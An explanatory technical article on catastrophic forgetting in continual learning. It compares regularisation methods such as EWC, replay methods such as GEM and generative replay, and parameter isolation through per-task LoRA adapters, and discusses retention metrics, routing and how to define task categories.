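# Separate adapters for separate tasks: how parameter isolation compares with regularisation and replay in continual learning

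## Forgetting, adapters and how retention is measured

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training a neural network on later ones. A network that learns to sort legal documents and then trains only on medical records may become good at the second task and nearly useless at the first. Continual learning studies how to train on a sequence of tasks when the earlier data is no longer fully available, because it has been deleted, privacy rules forbid keeping it, or there is too much to process again each time. Retraining from scratch on all the data avoids forgetting but is expensive. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) notes that companies tend to do it anyway.

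Most of the remedies that need fewer resources fall into three families. Regularisation penalises changes to weights or outputs that matter to earlier tasks. Replay mixes stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into later training. Parameter isolation reserves separate weights for each task and freezes them after training. Today this usually means adding a small module, called an adapter, to a large pretrained model for each task. Isolation is appealing because later training cannot change the frozen weights. How useful this is depends on how retention is defined and on whether the system can select the right weights for a given input.

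### Why new training overwrites old skills

McCloskey and Cohen gave the phenomenon its name in 1989. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit additions that involve a one until it got them all right, and then on the additions that involve a two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that the score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five trials of the new ones, and to 1% after five more. By trial 15 the network answered none of the old sums correctly. People also lose old material when they learn something similar, but gradually. Researchers had expected some interference in networks too, but Hinton and colleagues had wrongly guessed in 1986 that the effects of the many small weight changes on earlier tasks would mostly cancel out.

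Networks forget older tasks because gradient descent uses only the current examples. At each step, it computes how the loss, a number that measures error on those examples, would change with each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If a weight also serves an older task, the calculation leaves out any harm to that task.

A toy model with two weights shows this. Suppose the first task needs the weights to add up to 2, and training on it sets both to 1. The second task needs the first weight to be 0 and does not involve the second weight. Gradient descent on the second task therefore lowers the first weight to 0 and leaves the other at 1. The weights now add up to 1, so the model fails the first task. Weights of 0 and 2 would have satisfied both tasks, and training on both at once finds them. Real networks behave similarly. Van de Ven and colleagues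 point out that the same network that forgets when tasks come one after the other can learn both when their examples alternate, so a shortage of capacity does not cause the forgetting.

*Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) gives the general rule for small steps. Write g_old and g_new for the gradients of the old and new losses, and η for the step size. One step on the new task changes the old loss by approximately

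−η (g_old · g_new).

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the product is positive and the old task improves. If they point in opposing directions, the old loss rises. (In the toy model the old gradient is zero at the start, because both weights at 1 is a perfect solution. From the second step on, the gradients conflict all the way down.)

*Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) varied the conflict between two tasks by gradually changing the second from a copy of the first to its exact opposite, using the same inputs. When the tasks were identical, forgetting was zero or slightly negative because the extra training still helped. Forgetting was worst when the tasks were opposites and their gradients pointed in opposite directions. The paper treats gradient overlap as a local diagnostic and not as a full theory of forgetting,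 which seems right.

In language models, forgetting may also be quite concentrated. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) froze different parts of models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and traced most forgetting to the output embeddings of tokens that are rare in the new data. Output embeddings are the vectors used to score each candidate next token. Changing one optimiser setting for the output embedding layer alone removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in the seven configurations that trained stably. Some forgetting may therefore come from the optimiser rather than from a true conflict between tasks.

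Limiting how far the weights move also reduces forgetting, but a network whose weights barely move barely learns. This is the stability-plasticity trade-off, in which measures that help a network keep old skills (stability) tend to make it less able to acquire new ones (plasticity). *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) calls the failure to acquire new skills "intransigence". A heavier penalty on weight changes reduces forgetting but increases intransigence.

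### Base models, adapters and LoRA

Most current work starts from a base model, a network already trained on a large general dataset, whose weights normally stay frozen afterwards. An adapter is a small set of trainable weights added to the base model. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in *LoRA* (2021).

A layer of the base model multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns. LoRA replaces W with

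W + BA,

where B is a d × r matrix, A is an r × k matrix, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. The layer now computes Wx + BAx, with a constant that scales the second term. Training changes only A and B, while W stays frozen. B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model and departs from it only as training proceeds.

The saving is large because two thin matrices hold far fewer numbers than a square one. In GPT-3, d and k are both 12,288 for these matrices, so W has about 151 million entries, while A and B at rank 4 have 98,304 in total. Hu and colleagues cut the file for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB this way. After training, an engineer can add BA into W so that the model runs no slower, and can later switch tasks by subtracting BA and adding the product of another task's matrices.

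Isolation needs a separate adapter for each task and a way to choose among them. Freezing the base model is not enough, because if a single LoRA adapter trains on every task in turn, later tasks overwrite its shared weights, A and B. *ReCoLoRA* (Lu, 2026) makes this point about LoRA-style methods in general. Training one shared set of weights on each task in turn, with no protection against forgetting, is called sequential fine-tuning. It is the usual low baseline, whether those weights are a whole network or one adapter.

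### With and without the task label

A task label identifies the task an input belongs to. Some evaluations supply it at test time, and others withhold it, so the system must infer the task or do without the label. In adapter systems, a router is a rule or small model that selects or weights adapters for each input. An evaluation that always supplies the correct adapter uses oracle routing. Lu treats results under oracle routing as an upper bound, not a forecast of how a deployed system would perform.

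*Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) sorts continual learning into three settings along this line. In task-incremental learning, the task label is always available, just as someone who learns the piano and then the violin always knows which one they are playing. In domain-incremental learning, the problem stays the same but the circumstances change, such as driving in sun and then in snow. The label is missing, but the system can in principle manage without it because the possible answers are the same in every domain. In class-incremental learning, the set of possible answers grows. A model that learns cats and dogs first, and cows and horses later, must then tell a cat from a cow, though it never saw the two together in training.

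The same data can be used for all three. Split MNIST divides images of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each, for instance 0 and 1, then 2 and 3. The table gives the final accuracy that van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias measured for sequential fine-tuning, elastic weight consolidation (EWC, a regularisation method), and training on all the data at once.

| Setting | Question about an image of a 3 | Sequential fine-tuning | EWC | All data at once |
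|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Is it a 2 or a 3? | 84.3% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | Is it even or odd? | 60.1% | 63.0% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits is it? | 19.9% | 20.6% | 98.2% |

With the label, EWC seems to solve forgetting. In the bottom row, it scores about the same as a model that recognises only the last two digits it saw. A separate small network for each task reached 99.6% in the top row, but this method could not be used in the other two because picking the right network requires the label. A claim that some method "prevents forgetting" therefore means little unless the setting is known. Chaudhry and colleagues give the extreme case, in which each task contains a single class and the label is therefore the answer.

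Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LibContinual* that real systems often cannot count on having the task label, and Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe testing without it as the normal procedure for generative models in their survey *Continual Learning for Generative AI*. The distinction between having and lacking a label is less clear for language models than for digits, because a prompt can indicate its own task. A prompt that opens with "Summarise this conversation" more or less does so, but a question that could belong to either of two neighbouring medical specialties leaves the task unclear.

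### Scores, forgetting and backward transfer

Suppose a model learns tasks A, B and C in order, and after each one its developers test it on every task it has learned so far.

| | Score on A | Score on B | Score on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 90 | – | – |
| After training on B | 70 | 85 | – |
| After training on C | 60 | 80 | 88 |

The final average score is the mean of the bottom row: (60 + 80 + 88) / 3 = 76.

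Forgetting on an earlier task is the model's best score on it before the last round of training, minus its final score. Task A has dropped from 90 to 60, a loss of 30, and task B from 85 to 80, a loss of 5, so the mean is 17.5. Task C does not count, because no training came after it. Chaudhry and colleagues proposed this definition, which divides by T − 1 when there are T tasks. Other papers divide by T. Lu does so, noting that the last task's forgetting is zero by construction, and *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) does the same. Dividing by T gives 35 / 3 = 11.7 for the same table, which is a third lower for the same model. The discrepancy shrinks as the number of tasks grows, but many sequences in this literature are short.

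Backward transfer is the effect of later training on earlier tasks, for good or ill. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, compute it as the final score minus the score just after learning, averaged over all tasks but the last. Here that is (−30 − 5) / 2 = −17.5, the forgetting figure with its sign reversed. The two part ways when a task improves for a while before it declines. In an example from Chaudhry and colleagues, accuracy on a first task goes 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 over four rounds. Forgetting is 0.3, from the peak, while backward transfer is only −0.2, from the start. (There is also forward transfer, the effect of earlier tasks on later ones.)

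The names are less standard than the formulas. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) uses "average performance" for the mean of the bottom row, which is 76 in the table. *Low-Rank Adapters Initialization via Gradient Surgery for Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same term for the mean of the scores just after learning each task, (90 + 85 + 88) / 3 = 87.7. Guo and colleagues use "average accuracy" for the mean of all three rows' averages, which is 81.2. Metrics with nearly the same name can therefore differ by almost 12 points on the same results.

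Low forgetting can hide poor learning. A second model might learn A to 90 and then hardly change, scoring 45 on both B and C throughout. It would forget nothing and have a final average of 60. Ranked by forgetting alone, it would beat the model in the table, whose final average is 16 points higher. The final average can also hide differences between models. As van de Ven and colleagues observe, a model with 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one with the reverse scores, and only a forgetting measure distinguishes them. Some papers also measure learning directly. *Continual-NExT* (2026) reports accuracy on each task right after training on it, and Chaudhry and colleagues subtract that score from what a model with access to all the data achieves.

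Forgetting should be reported alongside accuracy, especially for isolation, because separate weights show zero forgetting under oracle routing however badly each of them learned its task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato ran 20 tasks of digits rotated by different angles and included a baseline with a separate network for each task. After one pass through the data, the baseline had zero backward transfer and 56% accuracy, barely above the 53% of a single network that trained on the tasks in turn and did forget. Their own method, which keeps some old examples and blocks updates that would raise the loss on them, reached 86%. The separate networks were at a disadvantage because each had a twentieth of the hidden units and saw only its own 1,000 images. An adapter builds on a pretrained base model, so the 30-point gap need not carry over to current systems.

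## How penalties and replay protect earlier tasks

Li and colleagues point out that the loss on an old task can't be computed once its data is gone, so a model can't avoid forgetting simply by minimising the old and new losses together. Regularisation and replay each use a substitute for the old loss. Regularisation uses a formula that approximates how much the old loss would rise if the weights changed. Replay estimates the old loss from a sample of old examples, or from imitations of them.

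A model with a single weight θ illustrates how much penalties or replay can achieve. Task A has loss 2θ², which is lowest at θ = 0, and task B has loss ½(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1. If the model learns A and then trains only on B, θ moves from 0 to 1, which reduces B's loss to 0 but raises A's to 2. Minimising the sum of the two losses gives 4θ + (θ − 1) = 0, so θ = 0.2, with a loss of 0.08 on A and 0.32 on B. This θ is closer to A's optimum because A's loss curves four times as sharply as B's.

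No single value of θ shared by both tasks gives a lower total loss when the tasks count equally. Parameter isolation would store two values, 0 for A and 1 for B, and bring both losses to zero, provided the system can select the right one.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) reaches θ = 0.2 without any of task A's data. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived it from Bayes' rule. If the datasets D_A and D_B are independent, then

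log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B).

The left side measures how probable the weights are given all the data. The first term on the right is minus the loss on B, and the last term does not depend on θ. The middle term, the probability of the weights given A alone, therefore contains everything that A's data contributes.

That term is intractable for a neural network, so EWC replaces the distribution with a bell curve centred on θ_A, the weights at the end of training on A. This is the Laplace approximation. The logarithm of a bell curve is a parabola, and because training on A ended at a minimum, the slope there is zero and only the curvature matters:

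−log p(θ | D_A) ≈ constant + ½ (θ − θ_A)ᵀ H (θ − θ_A),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of A's loss. H has an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many to store. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number per weight, and estimates it with the Fisher information:

F_i = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θ_i)².

The average runs over old inputs x and over outputs y drawn from the model's own predictions. Near a minimum, the Fisher information matches the second derivative of the loss, yet it needs only first derivatives. The loss for training on B becomes

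L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_A,i)².

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value, with F_i as the stiffness. The constant λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. In the one-weight model, A's curvature is 4 and θ_A is 0, so with λ = 1 the penalty is ½ · 4 · θ² = 2θ². This equals task A's loss, so EWC stops at θ = 0.2.

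Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs to penalise changes to some weights more than others. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues applied the same penalty to every weight, in a test on handwritten digits with shuffled pixels, the network forgot less of the old task but could not properly learn the new one. When they scaled each weight's penalty by its Fisher information, the network did both. They also used EWC to train agents on ten Atari games in sequence, but those agents had replay buffers and a few game-specific parameters too, so the results cannot be attributed to EWC alone.

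Keeping only the diagonal can make the penalty discourage changes that would not harm the earlier task. In the earlier two-weight model, with squared errors as the losses, task A needs a sum of 2 and task B needs a first weight of 0. After training on A, both weights are 1. Raising one weight while lowering the other by the same amount does not affect A, and the full matrix H reflects this, so a penalty that used it would lead to weights of 0 and 2, which solve both tasks. The diagonal penalty treats each weight's change separately. It leaves the second weight at 1 and stops the first at 0.5, and both tasks end with a loss of 0.25. H has rank 1 here, meaning that a single direction in weight space accounts for all of it. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that the Fisher matrix of image-generating diffusion models is close to rank 1, and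 uses a rank-1 approximation instead of the diagonal.

Even the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix is awkward to compute. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares five methods. The exact calculation needs a separate gradient for every possible output of every example. Popular software libraries instead add up the gradients over a batch and then square the total, so gradients of +1 and −1 cancel to 0 even though the weight matters to both examples. On five two-class image tasks, the exact version ended at 84.9% accuracy and the batched one at 83.4%, against 69.5% without EWC. Choosing λ is a larger problem, because the best value for the batched version on Split MNIST was orders of magnitude higher than for the exact one. A setting copied from another paper may therefore be badly wrong. To save time, van de Ven recommends computing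 the Fisher exactly on fewer examples, which gave 84.6% accuracy with 500 of them.

EWC may need even less computation, because common optimisers already keep a running average of squared gradients. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) found that this average worked slightly better in EWC than the Fisher.

With more than two tasks, the original EWC stores a set of importance values for each task. Online EWC merges these sets into one running total in which older tasks gradually count for less. *An Inclusive and Lightweight Approach to Federated Continual Learning for Cultural Heritage* (2026) builds on EWC for a setting where several parties train a shared model and keep no old examples.

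### Measuring importance differently, or preserving outputs

Synaptic intelligence, from Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, measures importance during training instead of afterwards. At each step, a weight's gradient times its movement gives its share of the change in the loss. Adding these up gives ω_i, the part of the total improvement that came from weight i. The importance is

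Ω_i = ω_i / (Δ_i² + ξ),

where Δ_i is how far the weight moved overall and ξ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The penalty on later changes is c Σ Ω_i (θ_i − θ_A,i)², where c plays the part of λ. Suppose θ in the one-weight model starts at 3 and training on A brings it to 0. The loss falls by 18 and the squared distance is 9, so Ω = 2. With c = 1 the penalty is again 2θ². In real training the gradients are noisy, which inflates the importance estimates, and Zenke and colleagues typically set c below 1 to compensate.

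Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017) point out in *Memory Aware Synapses* that a pretrained network may rely heavily on a weight that training on the first task hardly moves. This weakness in the method matters more now than it did then. If θ starts at 0 in the one-weight model, there is no movement and no improvement, so Ω = 0, and training on task B can then move the weight all the way to 1. The method is still used as a baseline. *Free-Energy-Gated Plasticity for Real-Time Online Motor Learning in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) compares its own approach with a version that updates the importance values continuously, because its stream of robot movements has no marked task boundaries.

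Memory-aware synapses, an alternative from Aljundi and colleagues, measures how sensitive the network's output, rather than its loss, is to each weight. A weight's importance is the average size of the gradient of the output vector's squared length with respect to that weight. Loss gradients shrink towards zero once a network has fitted its data, and this measure avoids that problem. It also needs no labels, so engineers can compute it from the inputs the system receives in use. Aljundi and colleagues give the example of a surveillance camera that always records the same kind of scene. Weights that matter only under other viewing conditions get low importance and become available for new tasks.

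*Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) penalises changes in the network's outputs for the old tasks, rather than changes in its weights. The method first runs the old network on the new task's images and records its outputs for the old tasks. It then adds an output layer for the new task and trains that layer alone before training the whole network. One part of the loss rewards correct answers on the new task, and another keeps the old-task outputs close to the recorded ones. The second part first softens the probabilities by taking square roots and rescaling, which turns 90% and 10% into 75% and 25%, so that less likely answers count for more.

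This needs no old data, but it uses the new images in place of the old ones. If a network trained to recognise animals is then trained on street signs, the animal predictions it recorded on the street-sign images may be a poor guide to what it knew. Li and Hoiem therefore treat joint training on all the data as an upper bound for their method. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also object that keeping the old predictions fixed prevents later training from improving them.

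### Replaying stored examples

Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues (2019) tested replay in its simplest form in *On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning*. Each step makes a single update on ten new examples and ten chosen at random from a buffer of old ones. *Continual Learning with Strong Experience Replay* (2023) notes that this is equivalent to joint training if the buffer holds all the old data. In that case, the one-weight model again ends at 0.2.

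A smaller buffer needs a rule for what to keep. Reservoir sampling gives every example seen so far the same chance of being in the buffer. With 100 slots, the first 100 examples go straight in. After that, the n-th example enters with probability 100/n and replaces a random stored example. A ring buffer instead reserves the same number of slots for each class and overwrites the oldest example in a class when a new one arrives. Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues found that reservoir sampling worked best except when there was room for fewer than about three examples per class. At that size it often dropped some early classes altogether, and the ring buffer worked better because it guarantees slots for every class.

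A buffer of just one example per class beat both EWC and sequential fine-tuning on all four of their image benchmarks. Their explanation is that the new tasks' data acts as a regulariser, which keeps the network from fitting the stored examples too narrowly even though it sees them repeatedly. In reinforcement learning, *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) reported only slightly more forgetting when the buffer was cut to about one in 200 past experiences.

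Recent systems combine these rules. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) describes a system that keeps short chunks of text in a ring buffer for recent material and a reservoir for long-term storage, and draws each replay batch from both.

### Gradient episodic memory

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato expected direct training on a small buffer of stored examples to cause overfitting. Their method, gradient episodic memory (GEM), uses the examples only to check that an update does not raise the loss on them. Before each step, GEM computes the new task's gradient g and a gradient g_k on the stored examples of each earlier task k. If g · g_k is zero or positive for every k, GEM uses g for the update. Otherwise, it replaces g with the closest vector whose dot product with every g_k is zero or positive.

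This rule lets the toy model with two weights learn both tasks, but it prevents the model with one weight from learning task B. With two weights, the gradients conflict after the first step on task B. GEM then changes the update so that the second weight rises as fast as the first one falls, and the weights finish very close to 0 and 2, where both tasks succeed. With one weight, any move towards 1 raises A's loss, so θ stays next to 0 and B's loss remains at about 0.5. Ordinary replay averages the gradients, so it allows a small increase in A's loss in exchange for a larger decrease in B's.

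Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues found that plain replay also did better than A-GEM, a variant of GEM that needs less computation because it checks only one gradient, from a random batch of stored examples. They argue that A-GEM underfits because it never trains on the buffer directly. The original GEM computes a gradient for every earlier task at every step. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato report that training on 20 tasks of rotated digits took 135 seconds with GEM, compared with 11 for sequential fine-tuning and 169 for EWC.

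### Generated replay

Where rules or contracts forbid keeping old data, a generative model can produce substitutes. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, pair a "solver", which does the tasks, with a "generator", which imitates their inputs. When a new task arrives, the old generator produces inputs like those of earlier tasks, and the old solver labels them. A new solver then trains on the loss

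r × (loss on new data) + (1 − r) × (loss on generated data),

where r sets the importance of the new task. A new generator trains on the same mixture of inputs, so that it can imitate all the tasks so far.

Generative replay would match joint training on the real data if the generator were perfect, so the method depends on the generator's quality. When Shin and colleagues replayed random noise labelled with the old solver's answers, it did nothing to reduce forgetting. A good generator can preserve accuracy over several rounds. In a chain of five digit classifiers, each trained only on the output of the one before, accuracy fell from 98.81% to 98.56%. Digits are easy to imitate, though, and a generator that memorised its training data would bring back the privacy problem. *Multi-Generator Continual Learning for Robust Delay Prediction in 6G* (2025) uses several generators and updates just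 one of them for each new set of network conditions.

The methods differ most in what they require after a task is over.

| Method | What must be kept | Old examples needed later? | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | Old weights, one importance value per weight | No | A pass over the old data before its deletion |
| Synaptic intelligence | The same | No | A running sum during training |
| Memory-aware synapses | The same | No | A pass over unlabelled inputs |
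| Learning without forgetting | Old network's answers on the new data | No | Recording and matching those answers |
| Stored-example replay | A sample of old data | Yes, with permission to keep them | Old examples in training batches |
| GEM | A sample from every task | Yes, with permission to keep them | One gradient per old task at each step |
| Generated replay | A generator and the old solver | No | Training the generator and sampling from it |

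### When the loss is not quadratic

EWC and full replay agree in the one-weight model because A's loss is exactly a parabola. A real network's loss is not, and the Fisher information matches its curvature only near the old minimum. Further away, the penalty can be too large or too small.

Suppose A's loss is 2θ²(θ − 1)². Its curvature at θ = 0 is still 4, but there is now a second solution at θ = 1, which is also the best value for B. EWC uses only the curvature at 0, so its penalty is still 2θ² and training stops at θ = 0.2, with a loss of 0.32 on B. Full replay uses A's actual loss. The sum of the two losses keeps falling as θ goes from 0 to 1, so training ends at θ = 1, where both losses are zero.

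EWC can also underestimate the harm to A. If A's loss is 2θ² + 100θ⁴, the curvature at 0 is again 4 and EWC again moves θ to 0.2, where A's loss is now 0.24. Replay stops at about 0.11, where A's loss is below 0.04.

A small replay buffer may represent the old task badly, but adding examples reduces that error. With EWC, more old data only makes the measurement of curvature at one point more accurate. The error in EWC's penalty is likely to grow over a long sequence of tasks, as the weights drift further from the points where the curvature was measured.

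### Use in large language models

Penalties over all the weights are rare for large language models, partly because they need so much memory and compute. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB at two bytes each, and EWC adds another 28 GB during training because it stores an old value and an importance value for every weight. Computing the exact Fisher is impractical because it needs a gradient for every possible output, and a language model has tens of thousands of possible outputs for each token. Sampling the outputs takes less compute but gives a noisier estimate.

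The estimates are also hard to trust. Lu, He and colleagues (2026) say in *MSSR* that the main obstacle to using regularisation at this scale is getting reliable importance estimates across billions of weights. A more basic difficulty is that the developers of a base model may not release its training data, so anyone else who wants to protect its skills has to measure importance on other data. *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2* (2025) applies EWC to all the weights of a language model and estimates the Fisher from MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in many subjects, so the penalty can protect only what those questions exercise.

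Adapters have also made the matter less pressing, because training a low-rank update on a frozen base model has fewer ways to do damage. But a single shared adapter still forgets, so some researchers combine adapters with regularisation. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) applies an EWC penalty while it trains a LoRA update, merges the update into the model after each task, and carries forward one accumulated set of Fisher values. It tests this method on image models.

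Replay remains common because it changes only the training data. It works with any model and optimiser, and with LoRA, and it adds no computation when the model is run afterwards. *Online Continual Learning* (2025), a systematic review of methods for streaming data, lists experience replay and related methods among the most widely adopted. In continual pretraining, developers mix some of the earlier text into the new text, and *Beyond Static Models* describes replay as competitive there despite the storage it needs.

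That survey rates storage needs as high for replay and low for regularisation. The reverse seems true for text when the penalty covers all the weights. Storing 10,000 examples of 5 kilobytes each takes 50 MB, compared with EWC's 28 GB. Getting permission to keep the examples is harder than finding space for them. Guo and colleagues describe methods that store a model's internal features instead of the raw data, which lowers the privacy risk but doesn't remove it.

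Much of the recent work on replay concerns when to replay and which examples to choose. MSSR borrows from spaced repetition, the practice of reviewing material at growing intervals. It gives each stored example a "memory strength" m, which starts at 1 and is multiplied by e^(−h) at every step. The decay rate h is higher for examples with a high loss and lower for those with high "stability", a second number that grows with each review. At a replay step, the chance of choosing an example is proportional to a power of 1/m, and a review resets m to 1.

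If two examples have decay rates of 0.1 and 0.3, their strengths after five steps are 0.61 and 0.22. With a power of 1, the harder example is then 2.7 times as likely to be replayed. The gaps between replay steps widen over time, and the share of old examples in the mixture falls towards a fixed minimum. Lu, He and colleagues present the forgetting curve as an inspiration and do not claim that language models forget as people do.

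On a three-dataset sequence, MSSR's average score was a modest 1.4 to 1.7 points above that of replay at fixed intervals for each of three language models, and training took only about 5% longer. The paper's finer comparisons are less dependable. It gives the average retention with a buffer of 512 examples as 62.1% in one place and 68.7% in another, so it is unclear how much data MSSR needs to store.

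## How separate adapters protect earlier tasks

In the one-weight model, the conflict between tasks A and B disappears if the system stores a separate value of θ for each. Early methods for deep networks similarly stored a whole network for each task. Much of the later work has focused on reducing how much must be stored separately for each task.

### From whole networks to small adapters

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, gave each task its own network, which they called a column. Once a column had learned its task they froze it, and the next task got a new column with random starting weights. Layer i of column k computes

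h_i(k) = f( W_i(k) h_{i−1}(k) + Σ_{j<k} U_i(k,j) h_{i−1}(j) ),

where h is a layer's output, f is a simple nonlinear function, W holds the column's own weights and U holds connections from older columns. The sum covers only older columns, so a new column can use what they compute but cannot affect them. This sharing helped in some cases. On altered versions of the Atari game Pong, two columns averaged 209% of the score of a network trained from scratch, against 181% for ordinary fine-tuning. On other Atari games the two methods were level, at 132% and 133%. The drawbacks are that the system grows by a network per task and needs the task label to know which column to use.

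*PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) fits several tasks into one network of fixed size. After training on a task, it sets the smallest weights to zero, usually 50% or 75% of them, and briefly retrains the rest to recover the lost accuracy. It then freezes the retrained weights. Training on the next task changes only the zeroed weights, though the network can also use the frozen ones. A mask records which weights belong to which task, and when the network runs an old task, that task's mask switches off the weights trained for later tasks.

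Each task leaves fewer free weights for the next. If the first task keeps half the network and each later task keeps a quarter of what is left, the second task gets 12.5% of the weights, the third 9.4% and the fourth 7.0%. In *Piggyback*, Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018) added five image tasks to a PackNet network in two orders. The error on bird species was 22.3% when that task was added first and 29.7% when it was added last.

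Their own method keeps the shared weights fixed and learns which of them to switch off for each task. Every weight gets a trainable score, and the weight counts as zero if its score is below a threshold. Weights of 0.1, 0.9, −0.5 and 1 might become 0, 0.9, −0.5 and 0 for one task, and 0.1, 0, 0 and 1 for another. After training, each task adds only its on-off pattern to storage, at one bit per weight. The order of the tasks makes no difference. The error on the bird task was 21.0%, about the same as the 21.3% of a separately fine-tuned network.

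Adapters such as LoRA shrink the separate part much further, as do soft prompts, which are short runs of trainable vectors placed in front of the input. *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes three prompt methods among its baselines. One of them, progressive prompts, learns a new prompt for each task and uses the task label to pick the right ones. Another, Learning to Prompt, isolates tasks less strictly because it selects prompts for each input from a common pool, so different tasks may train the same prompt.

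### The procedure today

Most current systems follow roughly the same steps.

1. Freeze the base model, including parts that are easy to overlook, such as biases and normalisation statistics.
2. Decide what counts as a category.
3. Train a new adapter on that category's data alone. It can start as a copy of an older adapter, since training changes only the copy.
4. Freeze the new adapter.
5. Store it, with a record of the exact base model it belongs to.
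6. At test time, choose an adapter for each input, using a task label if there is one and a router if not.

For models that handle both images and text, *Routing-Based Continual Learning for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) trains a LoRA adapter on one task's data, freezes it, and only then adds a small vector for the router to use. *CaLLM* (2026) activates one adapter at a time and keeps the others on disk.

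People who share adapters often get the record in step 5 wrong. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) randomly sampled 80 public LoRA adapters and found that only 7.5% passed basic checks that they matched their declared base model and changed its weights by more than a trivial amount. An adapter's update is a correction to particular weights, so adding it to different ones may do harm.

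### What should count as a category

A category can be a dataset, a domain such as medicine, a skill such as writing code, a modality such as images, a single user or a single document. Benchmarks mostly use datasets because their boundaries are already defined, while developers of real systems have to define the boundaries themselves.

Mind Lab's *Macaron-V1* (2026) is an agent model with four adapters, for chat, tool use, coding and generating user interfaces. Its developers group tasks that need similar skills and ways of thinking, and separate those that differ sharply. An earlier version had a fifth adapter, which the developers merged into the tool-use adapter. They did not train a single adapter on the same budget for comparison, so it's unclear how much the division helps.

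Splitting tasks too finely between adapters wastes training data. *Neural Networks Remember More* (Zeng, Li and Ayesh, 2025) uses a benchmark of five text datasets, including Yelp and Amazon reviews, which are both classified by sentiment. If each dataset had a fully separate adapter, the Yelp adapter would learn nothing from the Amazon reviews, and vice versa. A router would also have to distinguish Yelp reviews from Amazon reviews, even though the task is the same.

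Interference returns when one adapter covers too broad a category of tasks. *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026) compared one adapter per skill with a single adapter trained on pooled demonstrations. The separate adapters did better on all six skills, which were fairly specific procedures such as writing changelogs.

An adapter for a broad category may also have to keep learning. If a medical adapter learns cardiology this year and oncology next year, it trains the same weights on both tasks in turn and can forget cardiology. Keeping it separate from the legal adapter does not prevent this. The developers would have to retrain it on all the medical data, use replay within the category, or start a second medical adapter. *CLARE* (2026), a method for robots, automates part of this decision by adding an adapter to a layer only when the new task seems to need one.

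When categories overlap, picking the wrong one of two similar adapters may not matter much. *Skill-to-LoRA* tried loading an adapter for the wrong skill, and the model kept a good deal of its ability, more than it did with written instructions for the wrong skill. Inputs that need two adapters at once are harder to handle.

### A question that needs two adapters

Suppose a hospital's system has a medical adapter, trained on clinical text, and a chart-reading adapter, trained on graphs from business reports. A doctor uploads a graph of a patient's kidney function and asks whether the recent change is dangerous. The chart adapter can help the model read the numbers and the medical adapter can help it judge them, but neither can help with both. Classifying the question more accurately can't solve this, because the question involves both a domain (medicine) and a skill (chart reading).

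Loading one adapter may be enough if the base model can handle the other half of the task. If it can't, the developers could train a third adapter on medical charts. With ten domains and five skills, however, training an adapter for every pairing would take 50 adapters, compared with 15 for one per domain and one per skill. Data for a particular pairing may also be hard to find.

Another option is to switch adapters partway through, reading the chart with one and interpreting the numbers with the other. Mind Lab's system selects one adapter per user message, so it could do this only if the doctor asked in two steps. Each adapter leaves a short summary that the others can read on later turns. *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)* (2026) tested switching within a task, using a made-up data format and a made-up programming language. A fused adapter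 that held both skills did best when tested only on translating the data format, getting 44 out of 50 correct against the specialist's 23. But it failed every task that required several steps with tools, a failure that testing each skill separately would not have revealed.

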